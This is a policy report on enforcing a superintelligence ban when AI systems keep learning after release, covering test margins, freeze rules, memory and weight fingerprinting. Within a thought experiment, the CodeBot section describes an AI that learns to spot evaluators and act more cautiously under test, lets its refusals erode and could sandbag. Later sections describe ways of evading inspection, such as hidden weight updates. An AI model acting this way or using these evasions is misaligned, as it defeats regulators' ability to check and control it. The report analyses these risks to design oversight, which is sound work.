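# Prohibiting Superintelligence When AI Systems Keep Learning After Release

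## What changes after release, and what a prohibition would have to test

A proposed prohibition on superintelligence would ban creating or running AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted several versions, including a public statement, two international agreements, and bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Enforcers would need a way to tell whether an AI system is forbidden, and the obvious way is to test it before release. But some systems keep learning while people use them, so the results of a test done before release may no longer apply to the system in use.

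### Train, freeze, test, release

Developers of large AI models usually work in a fixed order. They train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. They then stop training, which freezes the weights. They test the model, sometimes with the help of a government institute, and then release it. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this order as Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy. Barez argues that people tend to overlook the freeze, although the test's value depends on it.

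He argues that a government institute's report on a model is useful to the public because people use the same model that the institute tested. The institute receives a model M from its developer, tests it and reports on its risks, and the developer then releases M or holds it back. If the weights change in use, people instead encounter M′, then M″, and so on. The report may still be accurate about M, but it no longer describes the model people are using.

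Testers try only a small share of all possible inputs, so they can miss an ability that a system already has, even if the system never changes after the test. But a regulator still needs the tested system and the one in use to be the same, because otherwise even a faultless test describes the wrong system.

Developers still have good reasons to give up the freeze. Barez illustrates them with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If its training data end in January, CodeBot has no information about a software library released in March. It cannot learn a team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake that a programmer has already corrected a hundred times. A version that learned from those corrections would be more useful, and businesses would pay for it.

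### Three kinds of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) classifies learning after release by whether the system keeps what it has learned in the text of the current session, in a store outside the network, or in the network's own parameters, chiefly its weights.

Context learning uses the text of the current session and lasts only until that session ends. For example, if someone planning a dinner tells a chat assistant about a guest's nut allergy, the assistant suggests dishes without nuts for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation, the user has to mention the allergy again.

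Stored memory lasts longer because the system writes notes, documents or skill files (instructions to itself for a kind of task) and rereads them in later sessions. Its weights stay fixed. An assistant that noted the allergy in March can leave nuts out of a menu in June. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include in this category systems that look up documents in an external collection before they answer.

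When a system updates its weights after release, the network itself changes in response to experience. In Barez's example, CodeBot's weights change when programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and the altered network produces all of that copy's later suggestions. Context learning and memory features are already widely used, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight updates after release as a subject of research.

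A single product can combine all three. It also matters whether users share what the system has learned. A developer can keep a separate memory or set of weights for each user, or feed everyone's experience into one central model. A regulator has one changing object to examine if the model is central, but separate memories or weights may mean millions of instances (running copies, each with its own history of use), and a finding about one may not apply to another.

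In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights and expressly excludes memory. He does so because a harmful document can be deleted from a memory store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights and leave the rest intact. That is a sound reason to worry more about weight updates, but a prohibition should still cover memory. A rule about what a system can do has to include abilities the system gets from its notes, even if those abilities would disappear with the notes. This report therefore uses "continual learning" in a wider sense, to mean any lasting or accumulating change in a system's behaviour that comes from its own use after release.

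Barez calls a model "frozen" when its weights are fixed, but Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only when none of the three kinds of learning operates, so that it handles each query independently. By this stricter definition, an ordinary chat assistant is not frozen even with its memory feature switched off, because it still adapts within the conversation.

### The state of a learning system

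Pacchiardi and colleagues use two symbols to distinguish frozen systems from learning ones. The input, x, is what the system receives at a given moment, such as a question. The state, z, is everything inside the system that experience can alter: the conversation so far, the stored notes, and the weights. The system draws its output from a probability distribution written p(· | z, x), which means the chance of each possible output depends on both the state and the input.

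After each turn of an interaction, an update rule computes a new state z from the old state, the input, the output, and any feedback from the environment, such as a user's correction. In a frozen system, this step has no effect, and z keeps its starting value, z₀. Each possible answer to a given question then has the same probability for every user on every day, though individual answers can still differ because the system draws them at random.

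In a learning system, the odds of each answer change over time. The same question can produce one spread of answers in January and another in June without a new release. Two instances that started from the same z₀ diverge as their users give them different work. The system also influences its own inputs. Its answers affect what the user asks next, and a system that acts on its own partly selects its inputs by choosing which tool to use or which page to open. A tester therefore cannot list in advance the inputs that the system will receive.

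Context learning is the mildest case. If a system learns only in context, z returns to z₀ whenever a session ends, and a tester can treat an entire conversation as one long input to an unchanged system. There are still many inputs to cover, but each new session begins from the state the tester examined. With stored memory or weight updates, z no longer resets when a session ends. Somebody has to wipe the store or reload the original weights to get back to z₀, which also erases the useful things the system has learned.

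Nobody can judge a system by reading z, since it may contain billions of numbers, most of which correspond to no recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose describing a system by a "behavioural profile", which covers its capabilities (what it can potentially do, such as plan many steps ahead or assist with chemical synthesis) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse dangerous requests or answer honestly). Learning can change either, but most proposed definitions of superintelligence concern only capabilities. A system's propensities could therefore, in principle, become less safe without bringing it any closer to the prohibited category.

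### Learning in use and new versions

A developer who trains an improved model on a year of feedback and releases it has also produced a system that differs from the one first tested, but this is not continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their main subject because they do not involve continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. They also exclude, for the same reason, one-off fine-tuning, in which a user deliberately trains a released model a little further for some purpose.

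The decision to issue a new version matters to a regulator because the law can require a fresh test at that point, and a certificate can refer to the version by name. Under continual learning, there may be no such point. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez asks whether a model counts as a new version after one million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

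The distinction between releasing a new version and updating a released one is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a developer retrains its model every night on that day's conversations and releases the result each morning. Formally, the developer releases 365 new versions a year, but to users it is one system that learns from them. A law that required a full test of each new version would cover this developer, at great expense, but not a competitor whose model updated itself every minute. Legislators who want to treat the two alike would have to base the testing requirement on how much a model changes, regardless of whether the developer calls the result a new version.

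### What the proposals forbid

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A note above the text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The initial signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The page listed 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

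The organisers kept the wording short so that many people could sign it, which leaves a lot for whoever drafts a law to decide. Even their own definition varies. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a considerably lower bar than "essentially all". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says in the same release that he does not regard the proposal as a ban in the usual sense, only as a demand for adequate safety measures. The word "development" plainly covers a laboratory that trains a superintelligent model. The signatories did not address whether it also covers a permitted model that becomes superintelligent through use, with no further work by its developer.

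A more detailed definition comes from the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans by so much that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition depends only on what the system could do, so its intentions and past actions are irrelevant. No tester can check this capability by experiment, because a conclusive test would require the system to destroy humanity. A tester would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The drafters instead rely on limits on training, and presume that anyone who exceeds those limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence.

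Article II also covers learning, since its definition of AI expressly includes systems that learn from experience and improve. It defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, by any search or learning method. That includes weight updates made during use but not stored memory, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The drafters also exclude prompting, and other techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters, from the methods used to create frontier models.

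*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a separate draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers one picture of what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that does not propose a ban, instead sets the threshold at a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. It includes large groups of cooperating AI agents among the routes to that level. If that route is real, testing one instance on its own could miss what many instances achieve together.

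Legislators have had to be more specific. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their bill, applies the ban to any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" what humans can do in a wide range of fields or tasks. The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar introduced companion bills in the US Congress on 23 and 24 September 2026, and both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January.

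"Match or exceed" sets a much lower bar than the Statement does. The phrase "can easily be modified" matters more for a system that learns, because it extends the ban beyond what the system can do today. The summary does not define "easily", and it is unclear whether the phrase covers a system that changes through ordinary use without anyone intending to modify it.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. It counts as a superintelligence system if it can cause serious damage to national security through its ability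 to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

The draft creates separate offences of developing, deploying and operating such a system. Deploying and operating one are crimes only if intentional, so a company might have a defence if its permitted system became a prohibited one by learning after release and the company hadn't noticed. Developing one can also be a crime if it is done recklessly. ControlAI would have courts presume a substantial risk wherever a person's activities have materially improved a "precursor skill", such as the ability to break into computer networks without human direction. A developer whose released system got better at this through use could well face that presumption, even if the system had passed its test before release.

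### Present ability, reachable ability and the learning process

These texts use similar language for rules that forbid different things. A ban can apply to what a system can do now, what it could learn to do, or the learning itself.

Suppose a regulator compares AI systems with the best human experts in 100 fields of cognitive work, and the law treats a system as superintelligent once it far exceeds them in at least 95. A developer submits a system with fixed weights and an empty memory. It far exceeds the experts in 60 fields, so it passes. The regulator's staff then give a copy six months of ordinary work, during which it writes itself a skill file after every task. When they repeat the measurement, the copy far exceeds the experts in 96 fields, although its weights have not changed. The submitted system therefore passes a test of present ability but fails a test of reachable ability,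 and both results are correct.

The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues lets us state the two tests exactly. C(z) is the number of fields in which the system far exceeds the experts when its state is z, and R is the set of states it can reach from z₀ by learning. A system passes the test of present ability, made at release, if C(z₀) is below 95. It passes the test of reachable ability if C(z) is below 95 for every z in R. Since z₀ is in R, a system that passes the second test also passes the first, but a system that passes the first may fail the second.

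Both tests are incomplete. The test for present superintelligence examines z₀, so once the system has learned something, the result describes an earlier state. R has no definite size until someone specifies how long the system may learn, how much computing power it may use, and from whom it learns. A user who deliberately steers the learning may bring the system to states that ordinary customers never would. A law against reachable superintelligence that omitted these conditions would be nearly unenforceable, because almost any capable learner might qualify given unlimited time and computing power.

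Under a ban on the learning process, an inspector doesn't need to measure C, only to establish whether the system learns. But the ban also covers harmless learning, such as a coding assistant picking up a team's naming conventions. Its scope also depends on how the law defines learning. In the invented case, every gain came from skill files, so under a rule based on the draft treaty's "training run", none of the system's progress from 60 fields to 96 would have counted as training.

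People hold five views of how a prohibition could still work despite these difficulties. One is to test each system once, before release, and set the permitted level low enough to leave a margin for whatever the system learns later. A stricter view is that only frozen, tested versions should run, so that people use the same snapshot (the complete state of the system when tested) that the regulator has on file. Regulators could also approve in advance the limits within which a released system may change. Those who doubt that anyone can set such limits reliably may prefer to retest the running system at intervals or after a stated amount of change. Others would limit the computing power used for learning, as Scher and colleagues do for training, because frontier work needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can trace.

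## Testing once before release, with a margin for later learning

The best argument for a single test before release is timing. A prohibition is meant to stop a superintelligent system from ever running, so if an inspector finds one six months after release, the law has already failed. Before release there is one snapshot, the developer still controls it, and the regulator can refuse permission. Afterwards there may be millions of instances with different histories, and nobody can recall them if the developer has published the weights. With a single test, the developer also knows before launch whether the product is lawful, and the regulator never needs access to users' private conversations.

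People who favour a single test can accept that the system will change. Testers first try to bring out the most that the system could do. The regulator then allows release only if that result is well below the forbidden level. The gap, or margin, has to be large enough to cover whatever the system learns in use.

### Bringing out what a system could do

Testers call the first step elicitation. A chat assistant may refuse to explain how to break into a computer network, and a tester who mistook the refusal for inability would underestimate what the assistant can do. Testers therefore ask for a version with as few safety measures as possible, such as a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has not trained to refuse. They can fine-tune it on the kind of task being tested or let it use more computing power on each answer. They can also connect it to tools and to scaffolding, the software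 that lets a model plan and act over many steps.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes these methods in detail. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as skillfully as the people likely to misuse it, and to testing it with the tools and scaffolding they expect customers to use. They also commit to reducing the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

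Removing refusals matters especially for a prohibition, because a ban on an ability applies even if the system usually declines to use it. The tester therefore needs to measure the ability itself. Fine-tuning also shows the tester some of the states that the system could reach by learning. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers already test various fine-tuned snapshots, and snapshots without the safety training, alongside the one they intend to release.

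### The margins developers use now

Developers already leave margins below their own thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These thresholds mostly determine which safeguards a model needs, whereas under a prohibition the regulator would refuse to allow its release.

The European code comes close to requiring a margin for later learning. Signatories must apply a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. They must report to the EU's AI Office the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. But the European Commission requires only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk, so each developer chooses its size.

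OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. For example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A regulator could borrow this rule, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the rule addresses only doubt about the model being tested, so a regulator would still have to allow for what the model learns later.

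Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no numerical margin for gains after release either, although the 2023 version set a sixfold buffer below its thresholds. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. A later version required that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That wording concerns improvements that people make to a model after its main training, so it would not obviously cover what a system learns by itself. The current policy instead commits the company to a new report on its models' risks every three to six months.

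Google DeepMind (2025) bases its assessments on "early-warning evaluations" and applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level. This also implies a margin, because a warning is useful only if the developer has time to act on it.

Signatories of the European code must also monitor their models after release, and OpenAI does so too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a research model goes to employees and before it goes to the public. The company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A regulator who tested only once would therefore depend more heavily on the margin than these developers do, and could not set it by copying the size of theirs.

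### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a regulator scores ability on a scale where 100 is the forbidden level. After thorough elicitation, a system tests at 70, which leaves a margin of 30 points. If learning after release then raises its score by 2% a week, its score after t weeks is 70 × 1.02ᵗ, and it reaches 100 in about 18 weeks. For any weekly growth rate g, the time to reach 100 is ln(100/70) ÷ ln(1 + g) weeks, where ln is the natural logarithm.

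The same formula can be solved for the score a regulator would have to require at release for the certificate to last a year.

| Growth in ability per week | Weeks until a system that tested at 70 reaches 100 | Highest whole-number score at release that stays below 100 for 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 36 | 59 |
| 2% | about 18 | 35 |
| 5% | about 7 | 7 |

Two systems could both score 70 on the test, and one would stay lawful for eight months while the other became illegal in under two. The test measures only their ability at release, but the certificate also depends on how fast they learn afterward.

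Steady percentage growth is also an assumption. If the system gained a fixed 1.4 points a week, which is 2% of its starting score, it would take about 21 weeks to reach 100. If its learning levelled off at 90, it would never reach 100, and the single test would have been enough. If the testers missed something and the true score at release was 80, growth of 2% a week would use up the margin in 11 weeks. OpenAI treats elicited results as a lower bound, which suggests that test errors are more likely to make a system look safer than it is.

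A regulator could try to estimate the growth rate before release by giving copies of the system a month of realistic work and comparing their scores before and after. That would be better than guessing, and the regulator could check the estimate against published measurements of how much systems gain by learning. But it would still have to extrapolate from one month to the whole period of use, and assume that customers would give the system similar work.

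A cautious regulator could instead assume the fastest plausible growth. In this example, a regulator who wanted a certificate to last a year and feared growth of 5% a week would have to refuse every system that scored above 7. That would ban many useful systems that nobody considers close to superintelligent. A smaller margin could allow systems that later learn too much. In the earlier invented case, a margin of 30 fields would not have stopped the system that went from 60 fields to 96.

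The regulator could also put an expiry date on the certificate. Choosing the date requires estimating the same unknown growth rate, and if the system has to be tested again to stay in use, the policy no longer relies on a single test.

### Barez's argument that evaluations expire

In a January 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez argues that the evaluation of a continually learning system "has a half-life" because every interaction can change what the system knows and how it behaves. He does not estimate the half-life's length, and his evidence is a thought experiment about CodeBot, a coding assistant he imagined.

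Before release, evaluators check whether CodeBot will write malware, and it refuses and explains why. It can give limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, with appropriate warnings. Its code follows standard security guidelines. CodeBot passes, and Barez then describes three ways it could change over the next six months.

The first is a growth in knowledge. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns from those conversations. It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody meant to teach it that.

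Its refusals may also weaken. Some users object when CodeBot refuses and say they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies its users, it learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to phrase questions formally and probe systematically. A system that picked up on these signs could behave more cautiously with evaluators than with ordinary users, in which case the tests would not show how it normally behaves.

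None of these changes requires anyone to have bad intentions, so a company that screened out every malicious user would still have the problem.

### How far the defenders' replies succeed

Defenders of a single test can reply that testers already examine states a system could reach later when they fine-tune it and remove its refusals before release. This method works well for the weakening of refusals, at least under a ban that concerns only ability. A tester who has examined CodeBot without any refusals knows what it can do once users have worn them all away. If that version scores 70, losing refusals cannot by itself raise the score above 70. A CodeBot that writes malware for anyone who asks would still be dangerous, but it would be no closer to superintelligence. Whether safe behaviour survives learning remains important for other laws.

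This reply only partly addresses the problem of growing knowledge. Testers can train a copy of CodeBot on exploitation techniques and see how much it improves. If it stays far below the forbidden level even after intensive training, a few months of conversation with security researchers are less worrying. But the testers choose the lessons and can use only material that exists at the time, while CodeBot will later encounter software that nobody has written yet. Its gains can also compound, because each lesson builds on the last, and a few weeks of testing may not show how far it will improve. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the same defence and grant that testers who fine-tune and probe a model before release have an aim analogous to their own, but object that current practice ignores information about how the system will be used.

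If CodeBot learns to recognise evaluators only after release, the test it took before release is unaffected. Later tests would be misleading, so this change does more damage to a policy of repeated testing and gives the regulator a reason to put most of the effort into the first test. A single test is vulnerable if the system can already recognise evaluators before release, which is why the precautions against sandbagging matter. If the margin runs out, a regulator who decides to test again may get a false result.

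Defenders can also quote Barez himself, who writes that continual learning at scale has not arrived for frontier models and that he would argue "it's pretty far by AI timelines". If he is right, regulators could rely on single tests for now and prepare something better. All three changes would then be less urgent, though none would be ruled out. A prohibition meant to last for years would still need a plan for when developers do update the weights of models in use.

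Barez's forecast also leaves out stored memory, which is already widely used. A CodeBot with fixed weights could keep notes on exploitation techniques it had worked out with one researcher and reread them whenever a similar problem came up. A tester can load a copy with notes and skill files before the test, much as they can fine-tune it, but only with files that already exist.

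## Allowing only frozen, tested versions to run

Under a freeze rule, the developer submits a snapshot of its system, the regulator tests it, and only that snapshot may run. The developer can keep training in its laboratory, but each new version must be tested before anyone uses it. The regulator still needs a safety margin for testing errors and better scaffolding, but not for learning, so it doesn't have to guess how fast released systems learn. A freeze rule doesn't stop a superintelligent model from emerging during training, so a prohibition would need other limits for the laboratory.

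### The case for a freeze

The main attraction of frozen versions is that a test result stays true of the system in use. Barez notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that this holds until the developer issues the next version. Since every copy is the same, a fault an inspector finds in one is present in all of them.

Freezing a system also helps accident investigators, who can load the certified snapshot and try to reproduce what happened. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that if a system's configuration changes in operation, the settings behind a given output depend on when it was produced, and the operator can identify them only with detailed logs.

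A freeze also makes violations easier to define. A prosecutor would only have to show that the running version differs from the approved one, instead of measuring the system's abilities and defending that measurement in court to prove it is superintelligent. Legislators could also make it an offence to leave learning switched on, whatever the system then learned. This would close the possible loophole in ControlAI's draft for companies that don't notice their product has become superintelligent.

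Users would still get improvements, but later. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes how this can work. The developer logs what happens in use, including failures and human takeovers, to find gaps in the machine's abilities. It then collects more data on those gaps and updates the model offline. The developer tests the new version on new tasks, old tasks and safety constraints, and releases it only if the tests are passed. Under a freeze rule, the regulator would control that last step.

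### Precedents in aviation, medicine and machinery

Aviation offers the closest precedent. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes", which means learning in operation. This is weaker than a ban, because the document isn't binding and only leaves applicants without guidance on getting approval for a system that learns in service. EASA also didn't treat freezing as sufficient, since it initially planned to reject machine-learning components at the most safety-critical levels even if their models were frozen.

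EASA published a proposed replacement in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation among the additions but does not mention learning in operation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can happen entirely before approval, so including it doesn't imply that a model may keep learning in flight. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, the proposal also puts artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Formal rules will take longer. EASA proposed a first set in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on them.

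In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started from a similar position. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) says that the medical AI products cleared until then had typically used "locked" algorithms. Zagoudis (2019) names two of these products, IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes, and Viz.AI Contact, which looks for signs of stroke in CT scans. The FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A chat assistant whose answers vary at random would fail the first half of that definition even if nobody altered it. A law on superintelligence would do better to require that the probability of each answer to a given input stay fixed, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' account of a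 frozen system.

The FDA also divided adaptation into two stages. An algorithm first "learns", for example when new cases enter its training database, and the "update" comes when the changed version goes into use. A freeze rule could permit the first stage and require a test before the second. But the FDA wrote its paper to move beyond locking, because it expected patients to benefit from devices that improve with experience, and it proposed approving some changes in advance. The medical precedent shows that a regulator can administer a freeze, though this regulator came to find it too restrictive.

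The European Union's Machinery Regulation is a less certain precedent. According to Intertek (2025), the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and practitioners and lawyers disagree about the term's scope. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Intertek favours a broad reading that also includes neural networks fixed after training, because their behaviour is learned and hard to predict. Under this reading, most machine-learning safety components would face the stricter requirements. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

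Freezing a model would let its manufacturer avoid the category only if the narrow reading is correct. Drafters of a freeze rule could prevent the same dispute by stating that the rule concerns changes after approval.

### What a legal freeze would have to cover

Many current designs keep the weights fixed and learn by other means. Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft, writes programs, checks that they work and stores them for later tasks. A second survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), notes that Voyager does this without changing its parameters. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a frozen model with an external memory and tests the combination on customer-service tasks in banking. The memory starts empty and stays active while the agent tries each task four times. In one version of the experiment, an agent that fails then receives the correct resolution once.

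Parts other than memory can also change. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), the model stays fixed while the scaffolding, skills, archive and memory of feedback develop from one round to the next. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a design in which developers train networks for sensing, reasoning and action in the laboratory and freeze them at release, while a separate memory gains new skills in the field. The maker of such a machine could truthfully say that its networks were frozen, even though the machine kept gaining skills. This is why *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) objects to rules aimed only at the model.

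A full freeze would therefore have to cover stored notes and skill files, and address retrieval indexes, which a system uses to find documents relevant to a question. The index is another form of memory if the system can add its own work to it. If only human editors can add documents, the system isn't learning from its own use, though a new document can still give it a new ability. Legislators might let editors add news and price lists but require a test before they add technical manuals in dangerous fields.

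A model that gains access to a new tool, such as a laboratory robot or a better code-testing program, can do more than before, so the certificate should list the approved tools and their versions. Tools can also provide hidden memory. An assistant that can send email or save files could leave itself instructions and read them the next day, even if its official memory is empty. Inspectors would have to check every place where the system can both write and read.

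Finally, the law would have to limit session length. It could not sensibly ban context learning, because an assistant without it could not use what the user had said a minute earlier. But an operator could make context learning work like stored memory by keeping one session open for a year, or by having the system summarise each session and paste the summary into the next. A simple rule would cap sessions at the longest length the testers examined and ban automatic transfer of text between sessions.

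Replacing the model does not necessarily erase what the old one learned. *Learning on the Job* reports that accumulated memory transfers across models, so an operator could load the old version's memory into a newly approved one. The certificate would need to state what was in memory during the test.

### Fingerprints of weights

An inspector can check billions of weights without comparing them one by one. A cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called its fingerprint. A SHA-256 fingerprint has 256 binary digits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, or roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. If someone changes a single digit of the file, about half the digits of the fingerprint change, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

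The regulator computes the fingerprint of the tested weights and writes it on the certificate. An inspector later computes the fingerprint of the weights on the operator's machines. If the two match, the weights are the same. A mismatch shows that the weights have changed but not by how much, because a trivial correction and a year of retraining both produce an unrelated number. Inspectors can therefore use fingerprints to enforce a rule that forbids any change, but not one that allows small changes.

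A match is informative only if the inspector has examined the weights the chips are actually using, because a dishonest operator could present the approved file and run another. An operator might also get around the check without swapping files. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, so many slightly different values share a code. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) claims that a language model can keep updating its weights while the released file and its codes stay the same. By the paper's own account, one of the eight steps in its argument remains open. If the method works, an inspector who fingerprints only the released file would miss the learning. To detect it, the inspector would need to examine the values in the computer's working memory.

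A fingerprint of the weights also does not cover notes in a separate database. Voyager could fill its library with programs and the fingerprint of its model would still match. The inspector could fingerprint the library too, but that would help only if the library was supposed to stay fixed. A memory that the law allows to grow will have a new fingerprint after every note, whether the note records a birthday or a method for breaking into a network. Fingerprints are therefore useful for little besides checking weights, scaffolding, fixed document collections and memories that should be empty.

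### Three versions of the rule

Legislators could freeze only part of this. Suppose CodeBot works with a programmer on Monday and starts a new session on Tuesday. The table shows what it could still use on Tuesday under three possible rules.

| What CodeBot acquires on Monday | Freeze weights only | Freeze weights and clear memory after each session | Freeze weights and allow memory of facts only |
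|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights from the programmer's corrections | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A note that the team uses version 4 of a library | Kept | Erased | Kept |
| A script for finding weaknesses in a network | Kept | Erased | Forbidden |
| A record of which attacks failed and which one worked | Kept | Erased | Unclear |

Freezing only the weights is the easiest rule to inspect, and it disrupts users least because hardly any of today's products update their weights in use. But it permits all the learning in Voyager and *Learning on the Job*, and it would have permitted the invented system that went from 60 fields to 96 by writing skill files. It is a sound safeguard against superintelligence only if gains from stored memory turn out to be small.

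Clearing the memory returns the system to its tested state, z₀, at the start of every session. This option best fits the argument for a freeze, but users have to repeat details such as a nut allergy each time, and an agent on a six-month project starts every morning with no record of it. Some users would keep their own notes and paste them in. An individual who does this by hand is unlikely to produce a superintelligent system, but an operator who automates the pasting has rebuilt the memory feature, so the law would have to treat the two differently.

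The third rule is meant to preserve the most useful part of memory. The assistant may remember the allergy and the library version, but may not write itself instructions or programs. But facts and procedures overlap. "The first three attacks failed and the fourth worked" is a statement of fact, and a capable model can turn it into a method. Facts alone can also add to a model's abilities, as a list of unpatched weaknesses would. The rule would also forbid harmless procedures such as "run the tests before saving". Someone would have to read and sort the notes, which are often private. I would be wary of relying on this distinction near the threshold of superintelligence, where sorting mistakes matter most.

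*RADE* (2026) argues more generally that a memory with no policy is "uncontrolled persistence", and a policy that nobody can apply consistently is almost the same as having no policy.

### Objections to a freeze

Barez describes the commercial pressure towards continual learning as "immense", and *Learning on the Job* argues that today's agents miss almost every chance to learn from their users. A law that forbids something so useful will face constant lobbying and evasion. But businesses have reasons to want fixed versions. A released model gathers benchmark results, security reviews, customers' own tests and sometimes outside approval, all tied to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* considers losing that certification a more serious drawback of continual learning than the computing time. Weight updates also tend to erase old skills, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing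 non-model gains* gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. The pressure to allow learning will probably be strongest for learning through memory, where both obstacles are weaker, which is another reason not to freeze only the weights.

Outdated systems can also do harm. A frozen CodeBot may recommend a library after researchers have found a dangerous flaw in it, and a frozen medical device can't adjust to the patients of a particular hospital. Human editors can supply some new facts through approved documents, and regulators can test urgent corrections first. These remedies work less well for machines far from any network. The CFAM paper argues that no dataset collected before release can capture what such a machine will encounter in the field, so it has to learn there, with only the computing power it carries.

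The best answer is to limit the freeze to systems that could plausibly approach superintelligence, which would exempt a robot that learns the layout of a mine. The regulator would then need a cut-off below which systems may learn, and setting it involves the same guesswork about growth as setting the margin for a single test. But a cautious cut-off does less damage than a wide margin, because developers could still release the systems that the margin would have ruled out, as long as those systems stopped learning.

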